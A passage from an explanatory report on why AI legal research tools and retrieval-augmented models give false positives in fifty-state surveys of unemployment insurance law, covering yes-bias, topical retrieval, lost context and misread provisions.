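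Westlaw's older index-based tool returned results for all fifty states. The librarians think it drew on a broader set of synonyms, but they caution that more results are not necessarily more accurate. They suggest that a more specific prompt might have narrowed the AI results to statutes directly on the subject, but they tried only one prompt and so did not test this.

### Asking about three states instead of fifty

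The number of states in a query can also affect the answer. Lexis+ AI let users survey every state at once or select up to three. Afane and colleagues compared these two modes using 24 questions about exclusions from unemployment insurance, eight each on elected officials, the National Guard and policymaking posts.

Westlaw AI always answered yes, even on the seven questions where that was wrong. Lexis+ AI changed 12 of its answers. On elected officials, only the answer for Nevada changed. On the National Guard, the answers for seven of eight states changed, from no to yes for Alaska, Arkansas, Georgia, Nebraska, Nevada and Washington, and from yes to no for Montana. On policymaking posts, the answers changed from no to yes for Alaska and Nevada, and from yes to no for Florida and Nebraska.

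Lexis+ AI gave 16 right answers out of 24 (66 percent) in the full survey and 20 (83 percent) when asked about three states at a time. Twelve of its yes-or-no answers changed. Since the net gain was four, eight must have changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The full survey had only eight wrong answers, so the 12 answers that stayed the same were all right.

For these questions, checking whether the two modes agreed would have flagged every error by Lexis+ AI and none by Westlaw AI. Covering fifty states three at a time takes 17 queries, which is far quicker than reading fifty codes. But the improvement may not extend to other subjects, because the sample was only 24 questions on three related subjects, and Afane and colleagues mention elsewhere that the two modes had comparable accuracy overall.

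Some of the changes may also have been random. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave leading models 500 questions based on real cases, each about which of two parties should win. The models sometimes picked a different winner when given the same question again, even with randomness set to the minimum. Separating chance from the effect of the number of states would require running the same Lexis query several times in each mode.

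### Whether language models lean toward yes

Westlaw AI's unbroken run of yes answers may mean that the language model behind it tends to answer yes whatever the question. Many language models favor one answer, though it is not always yes.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on short logic problems, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Fifteen models did better when the right answer was yes, which indicates a lean toward yes, and 14 leaned toward no. Only nine scored above 50 percent both when the right answer was yes and when it was no. Seven of those leaned toward no, some only slightly.

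Results on legal texts were more uniform and ran in the opposite direction from Westlaw AI's. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put questions about contract clauses and other legal material to five models, first as a choice between two labels and then in yes-or-no form. On 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o chose the second label 1,265 times but answered "no", which meant the same thing, 2,145 times. All five models shifted toward "no". Braun concludes that the models favored the word "no" whatever it meant, but they seem instead to have leaned toward rejecting the proposed answer. When the questions were reversed to ask whether the model disagreed, "no" corresponded to the first label, and all five models gave that answer less often than they had chosen the label. GPT-4o had chosen the first label 2,129 times but answered "no" to the reversed questions 1,476 times.

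A model may change its answer when a question is reworded, even if it has been given the relevant text. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 mostly small or older models the terms of an insurance policy and an account of a loss, then asked in nine different ways whether the policy covered it. They tested 138 scenarios, and only nine of the 2,070 pairs of model and scenario produced the same conclusion under all nine wordings. On the plainest wording, two models answered yes for every scenario and one answered no for every scenario. One wording was a double negative, which is hard for people too. But even without it and the three other wordings that most often changed the answer, the models were consistent in only about a third of cases.

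*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found that models tended to answer "no" when they lacked the information to decide. Supplying relevant text generally weakened this tendency.

The LaborBench results of Hariri and Ho allow a comparison of models on the unemployment insurance questions themselves. Let p be the share of questions whose listed answer is yes, about 0.42 in their experiments. A system's correct yes answers make up p × recall of all questions. They also make up its share of yes answers multiplied by its precision. It follows that:

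- share of yes answers = p × recall / precision

Without any statutes, GPT-4o mini answered yes to about 70 percent of the questions and Gemini 1.5 Flash to about 11 percent. When the researchers supplied retrieved statutes, GPT-4o mini stayed at about 70 percent, while Gemini rose to about 42 percent. Gemini's increase fits the finding of Song and colleagues. Its new rate was close to the correct proportion of yes answers, but more than a third of its yes answers were still wrong. The questions and search methods were the same for both models, so the choice of model greatly affected how often the system answered yes.

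Some newer models have such leans too. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten recent models on moral dilemmas, varying the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels. Several of the newest models still favored the affirmative answer after Huang balanced these factors. In GPT-5.6-Luna, one of these models, the preference was about half as strong at the highest reasoning setting tested as with no reasoning. Huang also found that wording and order had the greatest effect where a model was nearly undecided. If the same is true of statutes, a lean does more harm when the question is vague. The comparison is loose, however, because moral dilemmas have no text that settles the answer.

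None of these studies tested the commercial survey tools. Westlaw AI's yes rate of roughly three quarters is slightly above GPT-4o mini's. This could be due to an underlying model with a similar lean toward yes, hidden instructions from the vendor, or a design that summarizes whatever statutes the search returns. Afane and colleagues counted every state missing from Lexis+ AI's list as a no, so its low yes rate is not evidence of a lean toward no either.

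Users can check whether a tool tends to answer yes by also asking the reverse question. If it answers yes both when asked whether a state's payroll threshold differs from the federal one and when asked whether the two are the same, at least one answer is wrong. The reversed question should avoid the word "not". Hasan and colleagues tested models on matched pairs of questions and found that they were right 52 percent of the time when the wording was "incorrect" or "invalid", but 34 percent when it was "not correct" or "not valid".

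## How search by topic finds provisions that do not answer the question

A model can wrongly answer yes to even a precise question if the search step supplies it with statutes on a related subject. Most RAG systems rank passages by their resemblance to the question, but a survey requires the operative clause, the words in a statute that create the power, duty, right or exception in question. A passage that shares only the question's subject or vocabulary is a topical match. If a state has no operative clause, a search can return only topical matches.

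### Cutting the code into passages

A state code is too long to search as one document, so the software first cuts it into passages, or "chunks". Hariri and Ho used 1,000-token passages that overlapped by 200 tokens, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one passage would usually appear whole in the next. A 5,000-token section would become six passages. No passage spanned two sections.

Statutory sections vary widely in length. The average section of a state statute in Hariri and Ho's collection has 265 words, and the longest has 332,000. Surani and colleagues cite one section of the United States Code that has a few words and only modifies other sections, and another that has tens of thousands of words. In their trials, passages under 100 words often lacked the context a language model needed, while passages over 2,000 words were too complex for it to read reliably.

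Splitting a statute into fixed-length blocks also ignores how drafters organize it. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) warns that such splits often cut across legal boundaries, which matters in texts where a single word can be decisive. *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports better search results when German statutes were divided into sentences and numbered items rather than blocks of 100 words. Adding the surrounding text after the search did not make up for a poor initial split.

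### Scoring passages by shared words or by meaning

BM25, a common formula for ranking passages, scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages lose points. BM25 finds exact terms well but misses synonyms. A search for "food stamps" can miss a statute that uses only the program's current name, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program.

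Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text's content, are meant to solve this problem. If the question's list is q and the passage's list is p, the usual score is their inner product:

- score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Suppose a survey asks whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a worker's unemployment benefits, and the state has no such rule. In this simplified example, each text gets three numbers, for how much it concerns unemployment benefits, deductions and food stamps. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, without such neat labels. The question gets (0.6, 0.6, 0.5), and the state's sections score as follows.

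| Invented section | Numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deducting child support from unemployment benefits | (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.89 |
| Recovering overpaid unemployment benefits | (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.83 |
| Sharing wage records with the food stamp agency | (0.6, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.77 |
| Recovering overpaid food stamps from later food stamps | (0.1, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.76 |
| Keeping unemployment benefits during jury service | (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) | 0.60 |

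The child-support section ranks first, with a score of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.89, although it has almost nothing to do with food stamps. Because the score is a sum, strong matches on two subjects make up for a weak match on the third. But a rule about deducting child support is not legal authority for deducting food stamps, however well it matches the other two subjects.

Discarding passages below a minimum score would not reliably solve the problem. Another state might have the rule but place it in a section mainly about public assistance, with the numbers (0.4, 0.5, 0.7). That section would score 0.89, the same as the child-support section, so no minimum score could keep it and discard the child-support section.

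BM25 would probably rank the two food-stamp sections higher, because the word "stamps" is rare in unemployment law, but neither answers the question. Both kinds of topical match occur in practice. Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes to this question for Alaska, citing provisions on food-stamp recovery and on child support.

Hariri and Ho tested BM25 and three embedding models on LaborBench and found little difference between them. The average F1 was 0.654 with BM25 and between 0.661 and 0.681 with embeddings. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) describes a test with five questions that a document did not answer. A system using embeddings answered four of them anyway, one using BM25 answered two, and one using a simple keyword search answered none. Five questions are too few to rank the methods.

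### Inferring that a rule does not exist

A top-k search returns the k passages with the highest scores, however low those scores are. With k set to five, as in Hariri and Ho's experiments, the model receives five passages whether or not the state has the rule. Statutes seldom specify that a rule does not exist, so the model has to infer its absence from passages about something else.

The five passages on child support, overpayments and jury service cannot support any answer on their own, because a food-stamp rule could be elsewhere in the code. They therefore fail the test in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which defines a context as sufficient if it contains the information needed for a plausible, definitive answer to the question. A "no" is justified only if the search would probably have found the rule if it existed.

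How safe that inference is depends on two numbers. Let p be the share of states that have the rule, and r the chance that the search finds it where it exists. If the rule is in none of the retrieved passages, the chance that the state has it anyway is:

- p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

In Hariri and Ho's experiments, p was about 0.42. In a small sample that they checked by hand, the right section was among the top five passages 93 percent of the time. The formula then gives about 5 percent, so a model that answered no whenever the five passages lacked the rule would be right about 95 percent of the time in those cases. On these figures, the search is good enough to support a no, provided that the model detects that none of the five passages answers the question.

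### What retrieval changed on LaborBench

Hariri and Ho's results suggest that models often failed to detect when the retrieved provisions did not answer the question. Hariri and Ho asked language models the yes-or-no questions first without any statutes and then with the retrieved sections. They used models that are now old, testing GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 both ways, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B only with retrieval.

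| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without statutes | 0.536 | 0.452 | 0.515 | 0.481 |
| With retrieved statutes | 0.656 | 0.567 | 0.806 | 0.665 |

Retrieval greatly improved the models' ability to find rules that exist, but it improved precision much less. Hariri and Ho conclude that the models were still limited in judging whether a retrieved statute validly supported an answer.

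The limitation is clearer from the share of questions that a model answered yes when the listed answer was no. This false-yes rate follows from the published scores:

- false-yes rate = p × recall × (1 − precision) / [precision × (1 − p)]

The rate was about 45 percent both with and without statutes (p = 0.42). Precision rose only because the models gave more correct yes answers, so the wrong ones made up a smaller share of all yes answers.

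The average conceals differences between the models.

| Model | False-yes rate without statutes | False-yes rate with retrieved statutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11% | 26% |

Retrieval corrected some of the wrong yes answers from the two models that had answered yes too often from memory. Gemini had rarely answered yes from memory, but with retrieval it became more than twice as likely to report a rule that the *Comparison* did not list. Some of these answers may have been right, since the *Comparison* has gaps, but those gaps affect both columns.

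Hariri and Ho also tried asking the models for step-by-step reasoning and a citation. The models could reply that none of the five sections was relevant, and were told to answer no in that case. Precision rose only from 0.567 to 0.582, and recall fell from 0.806 to 0.794. The models found nothing relevant for almost a fifth of the questions, although the listed answer was no for well over half. Part of that difference is justified, because a relevant section can show that the answer is no. A state's definition of "employer", for example, is relevant even if it matches the federal one.

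The hand-checked sample of 30 answers, all produced with OpenAI's embeddings, separates search errors from reading errors. The right section was among the top five results in 93 percent of cases, and the model cited it in 73 percent. When the model cited the right section, its answer was correct 79 percent of the time. Better search would not have prevented the remaining errors in those cases, because the model had already found the right statute.

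These percentages are rough. The right section was cited in only about 22 cases, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to about 90 percent. Hariri and Ho also report 77 percent accuracy when the right section was among the top five. No whole number of correct answers gives 77 percent of 28 or 79 percent of 22, but both figures fit if they are swapped. More important for false positives, the paper does not explain how the researchers scored a question when the state had no relevant section.

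Retrieval raised the F1 score by 0.30 for Idaho but by only 0.05 for California, and the gains tended to be smaller in more populous states. With retrieval, scores ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. Hariri and Ho searched almost 3,000 measures of state policy and institutions for an explanation and found none that held up statistically. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the error rate for any one state in a survey.

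### Passages cut off from their context

A search can find the right place in the code and still give the model a misleading piece of it. Surani and colleagues illustrate this with a paragraph of federal law, 22 U.S.C. § 9682(a)(1)(C). On its own, the paragraph is a fragment about "any efficiencies or cost savings achieved", or additional costs incurred, when agencies, staff and assets move to "the Corporation". It has no main verb, states no duty and does not identify the corporation.

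An ordinary RAG system might add the text immediately before and after the retrieved passage. The paragraph before it concerns the consolidation of agencies. The one after it requires the President to consult certain congressional committees at least 15 days before sending them "the plan". These three pieces would give a model the duty to consult, but it would have to guess what the plan is and how the cost savings relate to it.

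The fragment depends on its lead-in, the opening part of a sentence that governs every item in the list below it. The lead-in requires the President to send the committees a reorganization plan within 120 days of October 5, 2018, and the plan must cover the cost savings, among other subjects. A definition elsewhere identifies the corporation as the United States International Development Finance Corporation. Together, the lead-in and the definition show that the fragment is part of a single reporting duty with a deadline in early February 2019. Without them, a model could misread the fragment as a standing requirement to save money, or miss the reporting duty altogether.

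The text after a passage can matter just as much. A proviso is a clause that limits or removes what the preceding words grant. If a statute lets employers make voluntary payments "provided that" they do so before a certain year, a passage that ends before the proviso appears to state a current rule. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) calls this problem "decontextualized normativity" and warns that a fragment separated from the whole may suggest nonexistent rules or obscure real conditions.

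Hariri and Ho's systems avoided part of the problem by giving the model the entire section around each matching passage. This restores a lead-in or proviso from the same section but not a definition from another one. For example, section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines the terms for all of chapter 41. Surani and colleagues note that a system that only splits up the code would not apply those definitions to the rest of the chapter, and they designed STARA to attach such context to each passage before classifying it.

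Lost context also affects the search itself. *StrucChunk* (2026) argues that embeddings cannot tell similarly worded provisions apart unless they include each provision's place in the code. A rule on weekly benefits for injured workers may look almost identical to one for unemployed workers once the chapter heading is gone. *CRAwLeR* (2026) tests for a related problem, in which a passage's relevance is clear only from another passage linked to it by an explicit cross-reference.

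### How models respond to unhelpful passages

Research outside law has measured how far such passages mislead a model. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave models a question with one irrelevant passage and told them to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model would answer anyway:

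- distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

Irrelevant passages that a search engine ranked higher were more distracting to the model that read them. Reranking, in which a second model reorders the results, made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting still. This is probably because a passage that misleads the search engine is also likely to mislead the model reading it. A better search engine may therefore leave a survey tool with more misleading passages for states that have no rule.

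Even when the model also had the right passage, adding a passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 cut accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The accuracy of the largest model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent.

Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write several kinds of distracting passages, and those on a merely related topic misled models least. Their example for a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth was a passage giving his son's, which resembles offering a child-support rule in place of a food-stamp rule. This complicates the comparison with statutes, because a shared topic is evidently not enough to mislead a model reliably. Yes-or-no questions may be more vulnerable, however, because the wrong passage does not have to supply a date or name that looks out of place.

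Studies of how retrieval affects whether models decline to answer have reached different results, but they tested different kinds of questions. Joren and colleagues found that models declined less often once they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 18.6 percent. Part of that fall was an improvement, because the retrieved text did answer some of the questions. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, looked only at unanswerable questions and found that retrieval made models more likely to admit that they lacked an answer.

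The 300 unanswerable questions concern features of the video game Minecraft that players documented only after the searchable pages were collected. The search returned related pages without the answer, such as a list of other kinds of horse armor for a question about copper horse armor. Twenty-seven models, some tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, correctly stated that they could not answer in an average of 17.1 percent of cases without retrieval and 56.4 percent with one search. Allowing up to two more searches lowered the rate to 46.4 percent. Neither larger nor newer models did significantly better.

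Not all of these failures would be false positives in a statutory survey. Thakur and colleagues also counted it as a failure when a model said that copper horse armor did not exist, because the model had no way of knowing that. The equivalent answer in a survey, "this state has no such rule", is correct for a state without one. The study therefore shows that models often go beyond their evidence, but its failure rate overstates how often they would invent a law.

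Newer models also seem to handle bad search results fairly well. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia and told them that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer. When the search had found all the necessary documents, GPT-5 answered 15.5 percent of questions wrongly. When some were missing, it answered only 18.1 percent wrongly, because it declined many more questions. The error rate of the older GPT-4.1 rose from 22.4 to 31 percent. The paper concludes that the leading models already read documents very reliably and that developers should concentrate on improving search.

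Their results on false-premise questions are less favorable for surveys. These questions contain a deliberate error, such as a wrong name or date, and are probably the closest equivalent to asking about a rule that a state does not have. With retrieved documents, GPT-4.1 identified the error in 2.8 percent of them and GPT-5 in 50.5 percent. More recent models may do better, especially if a tool explicitly instructs them to check whether the rule exists.

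### Statutes from the wrong field of law

The commercial survey tools made errors that look like the result of topical search. Afane and colleagues found that both Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI frequently cited provisions from unrelated fields that had similar keywords. The tools cited employment discrimination statutes for questions about unemployment insurance, and workers' compensation statutes for questions about how states calculate benefits. Workers' compensation pays people injured on the job, and its statutes also contain rules on employers, wages and weekly benefits.

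Afane and colleagues suggest limiting a search to the relevant titles or chapters of the code. That would exclude discrimination statutes, but not a child-support rule in the unemployment chapter itself. Hariri and Ho's systems searched only unemployment insurance law and still often answered yes when the listed answer was no. A broad search can also succeed, since STARA consistently found the correct unemployment provisions when it searched complete codes.

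The share of errors caused by the vendors' search methods can only be inferred, because neither company discloses its search algorithm or the exact database behind its tool. Afane and colleagues therefore could not determine whether errors came from gaps in the database or from faulty retrieval. The language model may also have received the right section and cited the wrong one.

*Legal RAG Bench* (2026) offers a way to separate these causes when a supporting passage exists. It counts an error as a retrieval error if the search missed that passage and the model gave a wrong answer that was faithful to the text it received. This definition does not fit the typical false positive, because a state without the rule has no supporting passage to miss. Even a perfect search can return only related provisions for such a state, and the error occurs when the model treats one of them as the answer.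 If vendors let users see every passage the search returned, including those the answer does not cite, users could at least tell whether the model had better evidence available.

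## How a related provision is read as the one asked about

Afane and colleagues describe the tools' answers to four unemployment insurance questions in enough detail to show how a model can mistake a related provision for the operative clause. Often the cited section exists and the tool summarizes it fairly, but the tool's conclusion does not follow from it.

The table shows each tool's apparent false positives on these questions and how many of them the researchers accepted as correct after reading the statutes.

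| Question about each state | Westlaw AI: apparent false positives | Correct after all | Lexis+ AI: apparent false positives | Correct after all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits? | 21 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Does it have an alternative base period? | 12 | 1 or 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Does it calculate weekly benefits from several quarters' wages? | 21 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
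| Can employers make voluntary payments to lower their tax rate? | 16 | 0 | 0 | – |

### Deducting food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Monetary Entitlement*, a chapter of the *Comparison*, explains that states need a specific rule before they can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Under federal law, a state can use money from its unemployment fund only to pay unemployment compensation, apart from some explicit exceptions. One exception allows, but does not require, states to deduct food-stamp debts. The chapter lists 28 states and the Virgin Islands, but not Alaska, as having authorized the deduction.

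An operative clause in section 25-11-14 of the Alabama code clearly authorizes an official to "deduct and withhold from any unemployment compensation" what a claimant owes for food stamps. The power, the debt and the source of the money all appear in that one provision.

For Alaska, Westlaw AI answered "TRUE", provided the state's unemployment and food-stamp agencies agree to make the deductions. It cited three statutes and one regulation in support, all of them real. The descriptions of the law below follow Afane and colleagues.

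| Citation | What the provision covers | What Westlaw AI inferred |
|---|---|---|
| AS 23.20.401 | Deducting child support from unemployment benefits | Alaska can deduct other amounts "when authorized by law or agreement" |
| AS 23.20.085 | Arrangements with other states and federal agencies for paying unemployment benefits | Alaska can coordinate food-stamp deductions "if agreed upon" |
| AS 23.20.390 | Recovering overpaid unemployment benefits from later ones | Alaska can recover food-stamp debts in the same way |
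| 7 AAC 46.021 | Collecting food-stamp debts within the food-stamp program | This fits the federal policy that permits the deduction |

The child-support argument is circular. Westlaw AI reported that the statute covers child support, then that Alaska can deduct other amounts when the law authorizes it, but the question was whether any law authorizes the deduction. The analogy is also weak because each deduction is an exception to a federal restriction, and permission to make one exception is not evidence of permission to make another.

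The remaining citations have similar gaps. The second provision concerns cooperation between unemployment programs, for example when someone has worked in two states. The third lets the unemployment program collect its own debts, not those of another program. The fourth concerns food-stamp debts but not deductions from unemployment benefits. Together, the four provisions touch on every part of the question, but none provides for deducting a food-stamp debt from unemployment benefits.

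Two of these provisions are not evidence that a state deducts food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, because every state should have them whether or not it does. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, federal law requires all states to recover overpaid unemployment benefits from later payments, and to deduct child support when the state's enforcement agency is collecting it.

A tool that accepts such rules as evidence will answer yes for almost every state, and Westlaw AI apparently did. The department's list omits only 22 states, and the tool had 21 apparent false positives, though the edition used for the test may list slightly different states. Twenty of these were errors, and Afane and colleagues found the same misreadings of child-support, overpayment and interstate provisions throughout.

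STARA made one error on this question. It treated a Michigan section as authority to deduct food-stamp debts, but the section covers sharing information with the US Department of Agriculture for the food-stamp program.

Lexis+ AI had no false positives, but one of its three correct answers cited the wrong section. It listed New Hampshire among the states with the authority, cited a section on self-employment assistance, and added that the statute "does not explicitly address SNAP overissuances" (SNAP is the food-stamp program). The answer counted as correct because the *Comparison* lists New Hampshire, but a lawyer who cited that section would have no legal support for the deduction.

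### Alternative and extended base periods

To qualify for unemployment benefits, a worker needs enough earnings during a base period, usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters before the claim. For a claim filed in May 2026, that means January to December 2025. Wages from early 2026 do not count, which can disqualify someone who started working recently. Many states therefore have an alternative base period, typically the last four completed quarters, for workers who do not qualify under the regular one.

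An extended base period lets people with few or no recent wages, typically because of an illness or injury, use wages from before they stopped working. The example below applies Indiana's version to a worker who was injured in January 2025 and then received workers' compensation.

| Base period | Whom it is for | Wages that count for a claim in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | All claimants | January to December 2025 |
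| Alternative | Claimants with too little in the regular period | April 2025 to March 2026 |
| Extended | Injured workers with too little in the regular period | October 2023 to September 2024 |

Westlaw AI reported the extended base periods of Indiana, Kentucky and Texas as alternative base periods. Lexis+ AI made the same mistake for Texas, whose rule covers workers with a medically verifiable injury or illness.

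These are among the more forgivable errors in the study. In ordinary English, a substitute period for injured workers is an alternative base period, and the U.S. Department of Labor notes that some state laws use that name for extended base periods. Afane and colleagues gave Westlaw AI a shortened question, which they do not print and which may not have explained the distinction. For Kentucky, however, Westlaw AI answered yes even though both the statute and the tool's own answer use the term "extended base period".

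Both commercial tools also misread a Tennessee rule that prevents the same wages from counting toward two claims. Wages can be counted twice because a 52-week benefit year is slightly shorter than a calendar year. Suppose a worker's first benefit year began on October 1, 2023, with a base period of July 2022 to June 2023. A new claim 52 weeks later, on September 29, 2024, would normally use wages from April 2023 to March 2024, so the wages from April to June 2023 would count twice. Tennessee's rule shifts the new base period to the last four completed quarters, July 2023 to June 2024.

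Tennessee's rule uses the same four quarters as an alternative base period would, but for a different reason. It applies because an earlier claim used one of the quarters, whether or not the worker has enough wages. Lexis+ AI wrongly reported that the rule was for "individuals who lack sufficient wages in the regular base period", a condition that comes from the question and is not in the provision.

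The answer key may not apply this distinction consistently. It counts Arizona as having an alternative base period, but *Monetary Entitlement* lists only extended base periods for that state, including a rule for overlapping claims that resembles Tennessee's. The entry may be different in the edition used for the test.

For most of the other disputed states, Westlaw AI cited no similar rule that it could have misread. It reported that Louisiana and Mississippi let claimants who do not qualify under the regular base period use the last four completed quarters, but the sections it cited only define the regular base period and set conditions for receiving benefits. For Alabama, Lexis+ AI likewise cited no similar rule, only a section on relieving employers of benefit charges after events such as natural disasters and another on benefits for maritime workers.

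Wyoming is a harder case. Its statute defines the base period as the usual four quarters "or any other twelve (12) month period specified by commission regulation". STARA treated this as an alternative base period, and Westlaw AI also answered that Wyoming has one. But the clause only lets the commission choose another period. Claimants with too few wages have an alternative only if the commission has used that power, and a reader can't tell that from the statute alone.

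Missouri's section 288.501, by contrast, expressly creates an "alternate base period" for people without enough wages in the regular one. The *Comparison* omitted it, but all three tools found it.

The study's summary table counts one of Westlaw AI's 12 apparent false positives on this question as correct, while an appendix treats all 12 as errors. The appendix names North Carolina among the 12 but not Missouri, though elsewhere it reports that Westlaw AI correctly identified Missouri. *Monetary Entitlement* lists an alternative base period for North Carolina and none for Missouri. Most likely, the appendix should name Missouri instead of North Carolina, and the table's count of 11 errors is correct.

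This explanation also fits the totals. The *Comparison* lists 38 states with an alternative base period, which leaves 12 others. Westlaw AI answered yes for all 12 and for 37 of the 38. It answered no only for South Dakota, one of the 38.

### Qualifying for benefits and calculating them

Another question was whether a state uses the multi-quarter method, which bases the weekly benefit on wages from more than one quarter, often the two highest. Slightly more than half of the states instead use the high-quarter method, which counts only the quarter with the highest earnings. Those states may still use wages from other quarters to decide whether a worker qualifies, and both tools confused this eligibility test with the benefit calculation.

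Three hypothetical workers show the difference. Each earned $9,200 in their best quarter and has no dependents. The amounts follow the formulas that the U.S. Department of Labor lists for January 2026. Iowa and Wisconsin use the high-quarter method, and Vermont uses the multi-quarter method.

| | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | $9,200 | $9,200 | $9,200 |
| Second-highest quarter | $9,200 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
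| Other two quarters combined | $18,400 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $36,800 | $14,200 | $10,200 |
| Weekly benefit in Iowa | $400 | $400 | None |
| Weekly benefit in Wisconsin | $368 | $368 | None |
| Weekly benefit in Vermont | $408 | $315 | None |

In Iowa, a worker's total wages must be at least 1.25 times their highest-quarter wages, or $11,500 in this example. Cal falls short and gets nothing. Ana and Ben both qualify, and each receives 1/23 of their highest-quarter wages, or $400 a week, although Ana earned $22,600 more. Vermont calculates the benefit by adding the wages from the two highest quarters and dividing by 45, so Ana receives more than Ben.

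Westlaw AI cited Iowa's 1.25 rule and concluded that the state uses "a multi-quarter method for calculating eligibility for unemployment benefits". That describes the rule reasonably well, but the question was about the benefit amount.

For Wisconsin, Lexis+ AI correctly reported that the weekly benefit is 4 percent of wages in the highest quarter, but then described this as a method that incorporates multiple quarters. Only the highest quarter's wages enter the formula. The error may have arisen because finding the highest quarter requires comparing several.

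Whether some of the other answers count as errors depends on how one classifies a formula. Westlaw AI reported that Kentucky considers wages from several quarters in setting both eligibility and benefit amounts. Afane and colleagues rejected this because the cited sections contain no such benefit formula. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, however, Kentucky pays a weekly benefit of 1.1923 percent of all base-period wages. If Ana and Ben qualified there, she would receive about $439 a week and he about $169.

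Westlaw AI's description was therefore true, although its citations did not support it. Its answer of "yes" was wrong only because the department classifies formulas based on all base-period wages separately, as the annual-wage method. New Hampshire and West Virginia are also in that category, which explains two of Lexis+ AI's three errors.

But Afane and colleagues accepted Lexis+ AI's answer of yes for Oregon, which pays 1.25 percent of all base-period wages and which *Monetary Entitlement* puts in the same category as Kentucky and New Hampshire. If Oregon counts as multi-quarter, those two states seemingly should too, so the count of 15 errors by Westlaw AI on this question may be somewhat too high.

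### Voluntary payments for a lower tax rate

States usually charge employers a lower unemployment tax rate if their former workers have drawn few benefits, a system known as experience rating. Some also let an employer improve its record by making a voluntary contribution to the state's unemployment fund. Afane and colleagues counted a state as a yes only if a provision authorizes such payments and connects them to a lower rate.

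The researchers describe 15 of Westlaw AI's 16 errors on this question, in which it relied on the following kinds of provisions.

| State | What Westlaw AI relied on |
|---|---|
| Alaska | A standard tax rate, with reductions under the experience-rating system |
| Delaware | The state's method for assigning each employer a rate |
| Utah | The treatment of an employer's record when someone buys the business |
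| Alabama, Florida | Procedures for challenging a tax rate |
| Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland | General rules for calculating rates |
| Mississippi, Nevada | A reserve ratio for the whole state fund |
| Montana, New Hampshire | An option for certain employers to repay benefit costs instead of paying the regular tax |
| Vermont, Virginia | No specific provision, only the "general framework" or "general practice" |
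| Tennessee | The formula for an individual employer's reserve ratio |

Several of these answers present a general system as evidence of a specific right. For Alaska, Westlaw AI reported that the law allows reductions from the standard rate, then added that this "indicates that employers may take actions, such as voluntary contributions". Its answer for Utah based a similar conclusion on the rules on buying a business. But a state can vary employers' rates without letting employers pay to lower them.

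For Delaware, Westlaw AI reported that employers "may adjust their assessment rates", but under the section it cited, the state calculates and assigns the rates.

In Mississippi and Nevada, "reserve ratio" has two meanings. An employer's reserve ratio compares what the employer has paid in with what its former workers have drawn out. The reserve ratio in the cited provisions measures whether the state's whole fund is solvent. Westlaw AI wrongly claimed that an individual employer could improve this second ratio by making voluntary contributions.

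The option in Montana and New Hampshire also differs from a voluntary contribution, because the employer finances its former workers' benefits by repaying their actual cost rather than paying to lower its tax rate. Federal law permits voluntary contributions in § 3303(d) and repayment of benefit costs by nonprofit organizations in § 3303(e).

STARA had only one false positive on this question, an Oregon provision that mentions voluntary contributions but does not connect them to a lower rate, so it met only half of the researchers' definition.

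### Tennessee's missing 120-day deadline

Westlaw AI even reported that voluntary payments in Tennessee had to be made no later than 120 days after the start of the rate year and could not be refunded unless there had been an error.

The Tennessee Code's *Experience rating for employers* (2019), the text of the cited section 50-7-403, does contain the reserve ratio that such payments would supposedly improve:

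- reserve ratio = (all premiums paid − all benefits charged) / average taxable payroll over three years

Suppose an employer has paid $60,000 in premiums, its former workers have drawn $40,000 in benefits, and its average taxable payroll is $500,000. Its ratio, premiums minus benefits divided by payroll, is 4 percent. If the law counted an extra $5,000 as premiums, the ratio would rise to 5 percent and the tax rate might fall. This makes Westlaw AI's answer plausible, but the section does not authorize the extra payment.

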